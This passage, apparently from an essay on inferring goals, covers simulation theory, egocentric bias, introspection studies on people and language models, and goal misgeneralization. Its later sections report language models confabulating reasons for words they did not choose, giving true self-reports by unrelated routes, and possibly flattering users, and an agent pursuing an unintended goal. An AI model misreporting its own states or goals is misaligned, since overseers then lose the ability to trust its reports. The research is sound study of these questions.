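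1. We pretend to have his beliefs and desires. He wants to be at work by nine, thinks the bus may not come, and knows that the walk takes 20 minutes.
2. We let our own decision-making run on these pretend inputs, and it produces a decision to walk.
3. We don't act on the decision. We attribute it to him and predict that he will walk.

To infer another person's goal, an observer runs their own decision-making process with different goals and sees which one leads to what the person did. This resembles inverse planning, except that the observer uses their own mind as the planner.

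The main rival view is that people apply a *theory* of mind, a body of generalisations about how beliefs, desires and actions are connected. Goldman illustrates the difference with a case from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which two men reach the airport 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time, while Mr Tees's was delayed and left five minutes before he arrived. When asked who was more upset, 96% of people said Mr Tees. On the theory view, they know some principle about near misses. Goldman thought it more likely that they imagined being each man and noticed how they felt.

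Someone who predicts other people's decisions by simulating them in their own mind doesn't need to know how minds work, just as an engineer can test a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel without being able to solve the equations of airflow. If human decision-making has some odd feature, the simulator's own mind will have it too, so the prediction should be right. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols argued against simulation by citing a case where people's predictions were wrong. In an experiment by Ellen Langer, people who had chosen their own $1 lottery ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, while people who had received one without choosing it wanted $1.96. Stich and Nichols reported that audiences who heard about the experiment didn't expect this result, although they should have if they were simulating the participants.

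Defenders of simulation can reply that hearing about a lottery is different from holding a ticket, so the audience put the wrong inputs into a sound mechanism. That may be true, but the theory is hard to test if every wrong prediction can be attributed to wrong inputs. Many philosophers now think that people use both methods.

Goldman and Gordon also disagreed about introspection. On Goldman's account, the observer notices the result in their own mind and infers the same result in the other person's, which brings back Mill's analogy. Gordon thought that the observer imagines *being* the other person, and so doesn't need to infer anything from one to the other. On either account, the prediction is reliable only if the observer's mechanism produces the same output as the other person's when given the same inputs. The inputs must also match the other person's situation, beliefs, desires and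 bodily state, with none of the observer's own mixed in.

### Thirsty observers

The second condition fails when people can't set aside what they feel or know. Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003), in *Social projection of transient drive states*, asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. About 60% of those who were about to exercise thought thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger. About 90% of those who had just exercised, and so were probably thirsty, thought the same. The two groups' predictions of how they themselves would feel in the hikers' place differed by about as much, which we would expect if people were using themselves as the model.

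Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Projection of visceral needs*, found that people projected their thirst onto others more when they hadn't been able to satisfy it. The effect also depends on who the other person is. Bownds (2012), in *We don't project our visceral states*, describes experiments in which people standing outside in winter overestimated how much the cold bothered others, and people who had eaten salty snacks without water overestimated others' thirst. Both effects disappeared when participants believed the other person held opposing political views.

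So people seem to rely less on their own minds when the other person appears different. But political opinions have little to do with how cold or thirsty someone gets. Participants responded to a difference they had noticed, though they had no sign that it was relevant.

People's own knowledge, as well as their feelings, can affect how they interpret others. In a 2003 experiment by Boaz Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Dale Barr, participants hid a roll of tape in a paper bag. A "director" who didn't know what was in the bag then asked them to move "the tape". She could only have meant a cassette tape that they could both see, but 71% of participants tried to move the bag at least once in four attempts, and 46% did so at least half the time.

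This may not show a general weakness in understanding other minds. Rubio Fernandez (2017) questions whether the task tests that understanding or only selective attention, since participants have to ignore a distracting object. She notes that adults made almost no errors in the 1977 task from which Keysar and colleagues developed theirs. In *The unreliability of egocentric bias across self–other and memory–belief distinctions*, Samuel, Legg and colleagues used a task like the story of Maxi's chocolate. Participants were no more biased towards the object's new location when reporting where the absent character thought it was than when recalling where it had been.

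### Foxes that limit their families

Better inputs don't help if the other system works differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, takes an example from biology in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008). Before the mid-1960s, some biologists thought that predators limited their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Sterelny describes the best-known version in *Return of the group*. Vero Wynne-Edwards argued that the main function of territories in birds and other higher animals was to limit their numbers. Groups without such mechanisms would eat all their food and die out, while more restrained groups would survive.

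This is possible, but the conditions are demanding. If some foxes have fewer cubs, the rabbits they leave will feed the cubs of foxes that don't hold back. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky gives the condition for restraint to spread as

C / B < F

where C is what restraint costs the fox, B is how much it benefits others, and F is the average relatedness between a fox and those who benefit. If having one cub fewer allows neighbours to raise five more between them, C / B is 0.2. Half-siblings, with a relatedness of 0.25, would be close enough, but first cousins, at 0.125, would not.

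Yudkowsky thinks the biologists reached their conclusion by imagining what they would do themselves, and then found evolutionary reasons for it. In his view, this mistake had little to do with the mathematics. A person whose tribe is short of food might suggest that each couple have only one child, but it wouldn't occur to them that everyone should have as many children as possible and eat their neighbours' children. People search for solutions that people would like and don't usually think of the others. Natural selection has no such preference, so the first idea that comes to mind needn't be a likely outcome.

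In the 1970s, Michael Wade selected groups of flour beetles in the laboratory by the number of beetles in each group. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) report in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* that after nine rounds, the groups selected to be large averaged 178 beetles and those selected to be small averaged 20. Yudkowsky says that the beetles in the small groups had evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae.

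Wade's 1976 paper reports more mixed results. Some of the small groups were more cannibalistic than the unselected ones, but others took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs. Laying fewer eggs is fairly close to what the earlier biologists had expected. The paper doesn't seem to support the detail about female larvae either. Wade also selected directly for small numbers, which isn't the same as letting groups of foxes run out of rabbits.

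Group selection can also produce results that people like. Indiana University's *IU biologist's landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026) describes a review, co-authored by Wade, of 280 studies that found selection at more than one level. In one series of experiments, breeders chose the most productive cages of hens instead of the most productive individuals. By the sixth generation, deaths from pecking had fallen from 68% to under 9%, and egg production had more than doubled. The kinder prediction can therefore be right, but the case still shows that finding an outcome attractive, or thinking of it first, is no evidence that selection will produce it.

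### An alien studies human beings

The biologists could compare their predictions with what animals did, but a mistake about what another mind wants may be harder to correct. Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann proved the theorem about irrational agents, explores this in *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, where he imagines an alien called aAlice who studies humans. Members of her species are sincere when they speak in public and under strong emotion, so she assumes that humans are too.

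She finds plenty of evidence. People praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they also go out of their way to serve them. She concludes that the praise is sincere, because it fits how people behave, and that the mockery is some kind of social ritual.

Suppose we try to correct her. If we explain calmly and in private, she politely agrees, because she thinks calm, private remarks don't count. If we make the same points in an emotional public speech, we sound odd, because we are expressing calm thoughts in an unnatural way. She correctly decides that speeches of this particular kind are insincere, which makes her less likely to discover her original mistake.

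Armstrong's weaker claim is that a clever and well-equipped alien couldn't learn our theory of mind in a reasonable time. He also makes the stronger claim that she couldn't do so even with unlimited time and perfect rationality. The story illustrates the weaker claim but doesn't prove it, and Armstrong isn't sure that the problem is unsolvable in practice, since a few key assumptions might be enough to solve it. For the stronger claim he relies on the theorem, which implies that an observer needs normative assumptions as well as observations.

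One commenter objected that he knows his own preferences, so this knowledge must be somewhere in his brain, and an alien with a perfect simulation of his brain could find it. Armstrong replied that preferences are an interpretation of a system, not a fact about it. The alien would still need someone to label parts of the brain, for example as a pleasure centre, though perhaps it would need fewer labels than if it had only his behaviour.

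The objection seems to me stronger than this reply allows. With a perfect simulation, aAlice could predict what the commenter would say he wants in any situation, and what other people would say about him. She could learn to attribute preferences exactly as humans do, but the simulation wouldn't give her a reason to treat those attributions as correct. For that she would need an assumption, though it could be a short one, such as that people are usually right about what they want. Another commenter rejected Armstrong's premise that calm, private speech is closer to what people really want, saying it wasn't true of himself or of many people he knew. If humans disagree about that, it is hard to say what aAlice has got wrong.

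Another suggestion was that aAlice could test her theory by finding facts that people have a motive to lie about, and checking whether they tell the truth more often in public or in private. Experimental psychologists often run such tests. Armstrong answered that the psychologists start with roughly the same theory of mind as the people they study. aAlice would have to know what gives a human a motive to lie before she could design the test.

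### Checking the resemblance

People can misread other species when they use their own minds as a guide. A chimpanzee that draws back its lips and shows its teeth looks to us as if it is smiling, but primatologists found that chimpanzees often make this face when they are frightened or giving way to a more powerful animal. They had to record when the face appears and what happens next to learn this, because they could not have worked it out by imagining themselves in the animal's place.

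Asking other people doesn't help much either. If everyone who looks at the chimpanzee thinks it is happy, that may be only because they are all using the same kind of mind as a guide, and it could mislead them all in the same way.

Introspection is still useful, because an observer has to think of a possible goal before testing it. From our own experience, we can quickly guess that an animal may be hungry, afraid or protecting its young. We are less likely to think of goals that no human has, as the biologists found.

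They also suggest which goals are more likely. Suppose that in a creature's place we would want A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. If its mind isn't like ours, we have no idea which it wants and give each 0.5. If s is the probability that its mind is like ours in the relevant way, the prior probability of A should be

0.9s + 0.5(1 − s)

For a close friend, s might be 0.95, which gives 0.88, while for an alien it might be 0.1, which gives 0.54. Introspection can supply the 0.9, but we need other evidence for s, such as anatomy, ancestry or experiments that can distinguish a mind like ours from a different one.

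## Can a mind report its own goals?

Nina's choice of desserts doesn't show whether she likes chocolate or chooses it out of habit, so the natural next step is to ask her. People often learn about one another's goals this way. When a colleague leaves early to catch a train, we usually know the reason because he told us.

Asking Nina what she wants doesn't solve the problem by itself, because her answer is more behaviour. Her policy includes her answers to every question anyone might ask, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that any goal can fit any policy applies to what she says as well as to her choice of chocolate. If she says she prefers fruit, she may be reporting a preference she fails to act on, repeating what sounds healthy, or guessing. Her answer helps an observer only if it depends on what she wants.

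Even a correct self-report may add little to what an observer could infer from behaviour. Suppose Nina notices that she has finished a whole box of chocolates and concludes that she likes them. A friend who saw the empty box could conclude the same. Nina has *privileged access* to her preference only if she can learn about it in a way an outsider can't. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, contrast hearing a song in your head with inferring that one is playing there because you have been humming. To distinguish privileged access from this kind of inference, researchers often check whether outsiders with the same evidence can judge a person's preferences just as accurately.

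### The reasons people give

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In their best-known study, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

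Nisbett and Wilson thought people answer such questions by considering what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs. If so, outsiders should give the same answers. In a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, students read a job applicant's file and judged her character. The researchers had varied details such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The students' reports of how each detail had affected them closely resembled the guesses of people who hadn't read the file. Neither the reports nor the guesses matched the actual effects, except for judgements of her intelligence.

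These studies are better evidence about causes than about goals. A shopper who says she was looking for the best pair of stockings is right about what she wanted. If the last pair she examined looked better to her because it came last, she is also right that it looked best, and wrong only about why. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

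This defence of people's reports works less well against a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. Participants noticed at the time on only 13% of these swapped trials, and on no more than 26% counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. On the rest of the swapped trials, they explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none.

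The researchers called this *choice blindness*. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues compared the reasons people gave for their real choices with those they gave for the swapped ones, and found very few differences. If people normally explained their choices by remembering their reasons, we would expect the two sets of explanations to differ more, so the result suggests, but doesn't prove, that people also make up reasons for their real choices. The faces belonged to strangers and the choice had no consequences, so people may do better when they care about the outcome.

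Some striking cases come from patients whose surgeons cut the main connection between the brain's two hemispheres to treat severe epilepsy. The left hemisphere usually controls speech, and it sees only what is to the right of where the patient is looking. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient's left hemisphere a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene, and asked him to point to related pictures. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and to a shovel with his left, which the right hemisphere controls. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

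The half of his brain that was speaking had not seen the snow, so it couldn't have known why his left hand chose the shovel. Yet he explained the choice at once and without apparent doubt. A confident, sensible explanation therefore doesn't require access to the real cause, but we can't infer from this case how often people with intact brains explain their choices without that access.

### Interpreting oneself

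The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks we are in that position much of the time. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people learn about their own thoughts by the same kind of inference they use to understand others. He makes an exception for what we see, feel, picture or say silently to ourselves, which he thinks we can know fairly directly. We have to infer our decisions and intentions from these and from how we behave, and we do it so fast that we don't notice. On this view, Nina knows more about her tastes than her friends do because she has more evidence, such as her daydreams about chocolate.

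Reports of current intentions are the hardest cases for Carruthers. A woman filling a kettle can say that she is making tea without studying her hands. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called this knowledge without observation. If someone asks the woman whether she will ring her sister tonight, she may answer by making up her mind rather than by looking for evidence about herself. Saying that she will gives her a reason to do it, which makes her report more likely to come true. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people know their own plans better than observers do.

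Carruthers can reply that she heard herself think "time for tea" and interpreted that. Whoever is right, it makes sense for an observer who wants to know her goal to ask her, because she has evidence that nobody else has.

Morris and colleagues tested whether people also have an advantage in reporting what they value. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, which differed on nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for choices between films. Many participants had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

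Other people saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for describing them accurately. They were less accurate than the participants themselves, so the participants weren't relying only on what their choices revealed.

The weights amount to a reward function. Morris and colleagues also asked people about part of the planner, whether they had weighed every attribute or used a shortcut such as looking only at the most important one. These reports were also better than chance, but they matched people's choices much less closely than the reports about weights did.

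People might do well here and badly with the stockings for two reasons. The attributes were in plain view, and people consider such attributes on purpose, whereas nobody sets out to choose stockings by their position. The study is also limited by its standard of accuracy. A report counts as accurate when it agrees with the estimated weights, which themselves depend on assumptions about how people choose. By this standard, a smoker who sincerely says he wants to quit but goes on smoking would be wrong about what he wants.

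### Models that predict themselves

A fair comparison with an outsider is easier when the subject is a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, because researchers can train a second model on the same record of the first one's behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked a model, for example, what the second letter of its answer would be if it had to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". For a model that would answer "Fuji", the correct reply is "u".

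They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions like this about itself, and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o, a more capable model, to answer them about Llama. They also swapped the two models' roles. The table gives the accuracy on types of prompt that this training did not include.

| Whose behaviour | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

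More data didn't close the gap: GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a third model, without telling it about the change. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't simply repeating memorised facts about itself.

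The advantage was narrow. Before the special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Even after it, they couldn't predict properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5%. An advantage here would have been useful, since people would like to know when a model is just telling them what they want to hear.

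Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by *self-simulation*, in which a model works out internally what it would say and then picks out the second letter. A person can do something similar by imagining a dessert trolley and noticing which cake appeals. Neither the model nor the person needs to know *why* they would give that answer. An observer can learn more about a system's policy from such self-predictions, but could learn the same thing by running the model on the prompt and reading the answer.

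Some researchers therefore want a stricter comparison. In *Introspective Interpretability* (2024), Li proposes that a model has privileged access only if it explains itself better than an outside model with equal resources and access to its inputs and outputs. Such a model could run the same simulation. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) similarly requires a self-report to be more reliable than any report a third party could produce with the same amount of computation. GPT-4o couldn't run Llama in Binder and colleagues' test, so their result doesn't meet this standard.

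Other evidence is less favourable. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study that asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared their answers with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than other models' answers did.

### True reports with the wrong cause

Predicting one's next word differs from reporting a goal. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing goal reports in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary shoppers. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat, and his choices followed random weights on five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. The weights never appeared in the training data, and because they were random, GPT-4o couldn't guess them from common sense. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings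 as high ones.

When Plunkett and colleagues asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute when choosing for Macbeth and the others, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights they estimated from its choices. For the original model, without this training, the correlation was only 0.10. Training the model to report correctly on some shoppers raised the correlation for the rest to 0.74. The model never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation, so it couldn't have inferred the weights from its earlier choices.

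These reports are fairly accurate, but Plunkett and colleagues say they don't know whether the model was introspecting. Accuracy alone doesn't show that it was. For example, a man who always has lunch at one o'clock says at that time that he is hungry. He happens to be right today, but he said it because of the time and would have said it even if he had felt full.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey requires that a report causally depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. Lindsey calls this requirement *grounding*. A language model's report that it is a language model may be correct but ungrounded, if the model gives it only because its developers trained it to, without examining anything inside itself.

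The same thing could have happened with Macbeth's flat. Training may have created the preference, which then produced the report. Or it may have separately created the preference and a habit of giving the matching description. In that case, removing the preference would leave the report unchanged. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call this *causal bypassing*. They argue that grounded reports are more likely to stay accurate in unfamiliar situations. A stored fact such as "I take risks" may be wrong in a situation training never covered, just as the man who goes by the clock may be wrong about his hunger when he travels abroad.

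Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for grounding in the network itself. They trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on choices like Macbeth's and tested it during training. After 1,000 steps, its choices followed the intended weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000 that correlation had risen to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Since its choices already followed the weights closely at step 1,000, something besides the preference had changed.

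They then made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair reported accurately. For every model, they measured which parts of the added training mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, where 1 means the patterns are the same. This suggests that choices and reports had a common source in many of the accurate models.

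But the two groups overlapped, and some accurate reporters had low scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports through a process that doesn't involve the preference. An observer who only compared the model's words with its choices would not detect this.

### Inserting a concept

The most direct way to test for grounding is to change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, did this with the company's Claude models. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. The experiment had three steps:

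1. Record the activations when the model is asked about a word such as "bread", and subtract the average for other words. The difference serves as a pattern for the concept of bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials.
3. Add the pattern while asking the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

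Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said it noticed something before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and it gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

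An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. A commenter on Morris and Plunkett's essay suggested that an injection of "ocean" might instead push the model towards talking about the ocean, and that claiming to have detected a thought is a convenient way to bring it up. Lindsey then changed the instructions so that the model could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials, which makes the commenter's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

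Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on where in the network they injected the concept, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers, but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Neither model falsely reported an injection in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time.

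These models can apparently detect that something has happened without identifying what it was. Lederman and Mahowald found that stopping the injection before Qwen began its answer barely affected how often the model reported an injection, but often made it less likely to mention the right concept. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice that something has affected them and then make up what it was.

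Their controls also give some reason for caution. At one setting that worked well, Qwen under injection said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either of these, so a tendency to say yes can't explain the whole effect, though it may in smaller models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injecting a concept into Llama 3.1 8B made "yes" more likely whatever the question, by almost exactly the same amount even when the question was factual and its answer was no. Wording also matters. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a document about introspection reduced its accuracy from 75% to 38%, while a similar document helped a Qwen model.

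In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) ask what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's experiment, every injection also made the model's state unusual. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials with no injection but a strange prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had seemed to pass the original test, often reported an injected thought on these trials as well. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. The models may be generally sensitive to anything odd. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on Claude, because only Anthropic can alter its activations.

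They add that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model represents its own states. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity went above a threshold. Its reports would be true and depend on the state, but we wouldn't say that the rule was introspecting. Such a rule would be good enough for an observer who only wants to know whether someone has tampered with a model, but it wouldn't help one who wants to know the model's goals.

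Another of Lindsey's experiments, on intentions, resembles choice blindness. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, it more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting a different concept, or injecting "bread" only after the reply, didn't have this effect.

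So the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on the text in front of it. In this respect it did better than the people who defended a photograph they hadn't chosen, whose explanations seemed to come from the picture in their hands. But its claim was still false, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention to say it.

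## When are outputs alone enough?

A mind can be wrong about itself, so an observer may treat its reports about itself as one more kind of output, along with everything else it visibly does. Outputs are also all that most observers have. They can't look inside a colleague's head, and few people can inspect a commercial AI system's internals. So it matters when outputs are enough to infer a system's goals, and when an observer also needs to know how the system produces them.

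### Identical outputs, different insides

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines a machine that can hold an hour-long typed conversation about anything. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep those replies consistent, they base them on what Block's Aunt Bertha might say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that start with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that start with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

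Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", although it would reply sensibly to anything. If it makes a good pun, the credit goes to whichever programmer thought of it. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we can't judge from them how well he plays.

The machine is impractical. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and a conversation contains 100 of them, the list could have 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, which is more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against the claim that intelligence *is* the capacity to respond sensibly. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather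 than its internal processes, shows this.

Block was writing about intelligence, but we can ask the same question about goals. Suppose the machine types that it is tired of silly questions and wants to go home. We could take the intentional stance and correctly predict that its next few replies will be short. But nothing in the machine is working towards going home. The sentence is on the list because the programmers wanted to portray Aunt Bertha, so the goal that explains it is theirs. An observer who only wants to predict the next reply can ignore this, but one who is deciding whether to help the machine get home can't.

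Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, describes the reverse case, in which the inner state is present but the behaviour is missing. His "super-spartans" feel pain as we do and dislike it as much, but for ideological reasons they have trained themselves never to wince or scream. If asked, they mention their agony in a pleasant voice. Their descendants, the "super-super-spartans", won't even admit to being in pain, and they pretend not to know what the word "pain" means.

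Putnam was attacking logical behaviourism, the view that statements about minds are really statements about actual and possible behaviour. He compared pain to polio. Doctors first identified polio by its symptoms, but after they discovered the virus they decided that some people with all the symptoms had never had the disease. He thought pain normally causes groans and winces but doesn't consist of them. Whether it causes them in a particular person depends on what else that person believes and wants.

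The same is true of desires. What Dennett's mouse did about the cheese depended on its beliefs, and a stronger desire can also hide a weaker one completely. A super-super-spartan in agony presumably wants the pain to stop, but wants even more not to disgrace his family. Everything he does serves the stronger desire, so an observer who computed a reward function from his behaviour would miss the weaker one. Missing it doesn't make the observer's predictions any worse while his convictions last. But Putnam also imagines converting a super-spartan to our way of thinking, after which he begins to show pain normally. An observer who knew about the hidden desire could have predicted this change.

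Putnam thought observers could find out whether the spartans feel pain by examining their brains. Suppose that human brains give off waves that scientists can decode into a person's unspoken thoughts, and that the same code turns the spartans' brain waves into coherent complaints about pain. This would be hard to explain by chance. He added that scientists would have to reconsider even this evidence if they then found a second kind of wave, which decoded into gloating about how well the first kind was fooling everyone.

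### Behaviour or structure?

AI safety researchers have had a similar argument about whether goal-directedness depends on what a system does or on how it works. Some think it should depend only on behaviour, as long as this includes what the system would do in every possible situation. People want to know an AI system's goals mainly to predict whether it will be safe and useful, which depends on what it does. If two systems would act identically in every situation, calling only one of them goal-directed couldn't improve any prediction. On this view, looking inside a system is still useful because nobody can watch it in every situation, but its structure only helps people work out its behaviour and isn't part of what having a goal means.

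Others reply that this argument starts from a situation no observer will ever be in. We would need something like Block's machine, with its impossible list, to get two systems that behave alike everywhere but work quite differently. A real system has to compute its responses, and knowing how it does so helps an observer predict the ones they haven't seen. For example, the full version of AlphaGo, unlike the network inside it, searches through possible continuations of the game. It might be hard to tell the two apart by watching ordinary games, but an observer who knew which one was playing could better predict what it would do in a strange position.

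A further objection to the behavioural view is that even if we care about goals only because of their effects on behaviour, it doesn't follow that behaviour defines them, any more than symptoms define polio. Even if we knew all of a system's behaviour, we couldn't tell which goal it has without assuming something about its planner, as the case of Nina and the chocolate showed.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the first means all of a system's possible behaviour and the second mostly means the part that someone has observed. An observer who accepts the behavioural definition still has to infer the rest of the behaviour from the observed part.

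### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) show how wide this gap can be in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The levels varied, except that the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent became good at them.

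"Get the coin" and "go right" predict the same behaviour on all of these levels. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. They also found it in other games.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
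|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

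The third case is slightly different, because the agent didn't clearly make a mistake. Its training never determined whether colour or shape mattered. It chose the gem 89% of the time, but nobody could have predicted this by watching it reach yellow lines.

Looking only at results can also mislead an observer. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that got the coin in 59% of levels, but a program that just kept moving and jumping to the right got it in 56%, because the coin was often in its way. The agent's success rate is therefore weak evidence that it wanted the coin but wasn't very good at getting it. Its path was better evidence of its goal. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

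*Position* (2026) argues that a score can't identify a property of an agent if two agents that differ in that property could get the same score. The observer then has to look at how each agent got its score. Kagan and colleagues mention agents designed to explore as many different actions and states as possible. These can do as well as agents that maximise reward, but their behaviour is far more diverse.

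Moving the coin ruled out "get the coin" but left at least two other possible goals: going right and reaching the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested these by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

Looking inside the agent would have suggested the wrong answer. It had two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall and did not clearly change when a coin was present. An observer who took the critic to represent the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall or return to it. So internal evidence helps only if the observer knows which part controls the behaviour.

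More varied training made the agent's goal closer to the intended one. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. Variation helped less in the maze, where the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region near the corner.

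A test like this also has to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of ability. Langosco and colleagues did so on a small grid, using Orseau and colleagues' method for comparing agents with devices. One system went efficiently to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, and the method gave a probability of over 99.9% that this system was an agent. The probability was 7% for another system, which had memorised one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else.

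### A known goal in a new situation

With CoinRun, the observer could see what the agent was able to do but didn't know its goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer can predict an agent whose goal they *do* know. They make three main assumptions:

1. The agent acts as if it has a model of what causes what, and it chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to that model.
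2. The observer knows the agent's utility function and has seen the results of every decision the agent can make.
3. The agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it. Bellot and colleagues call this *grounding*.

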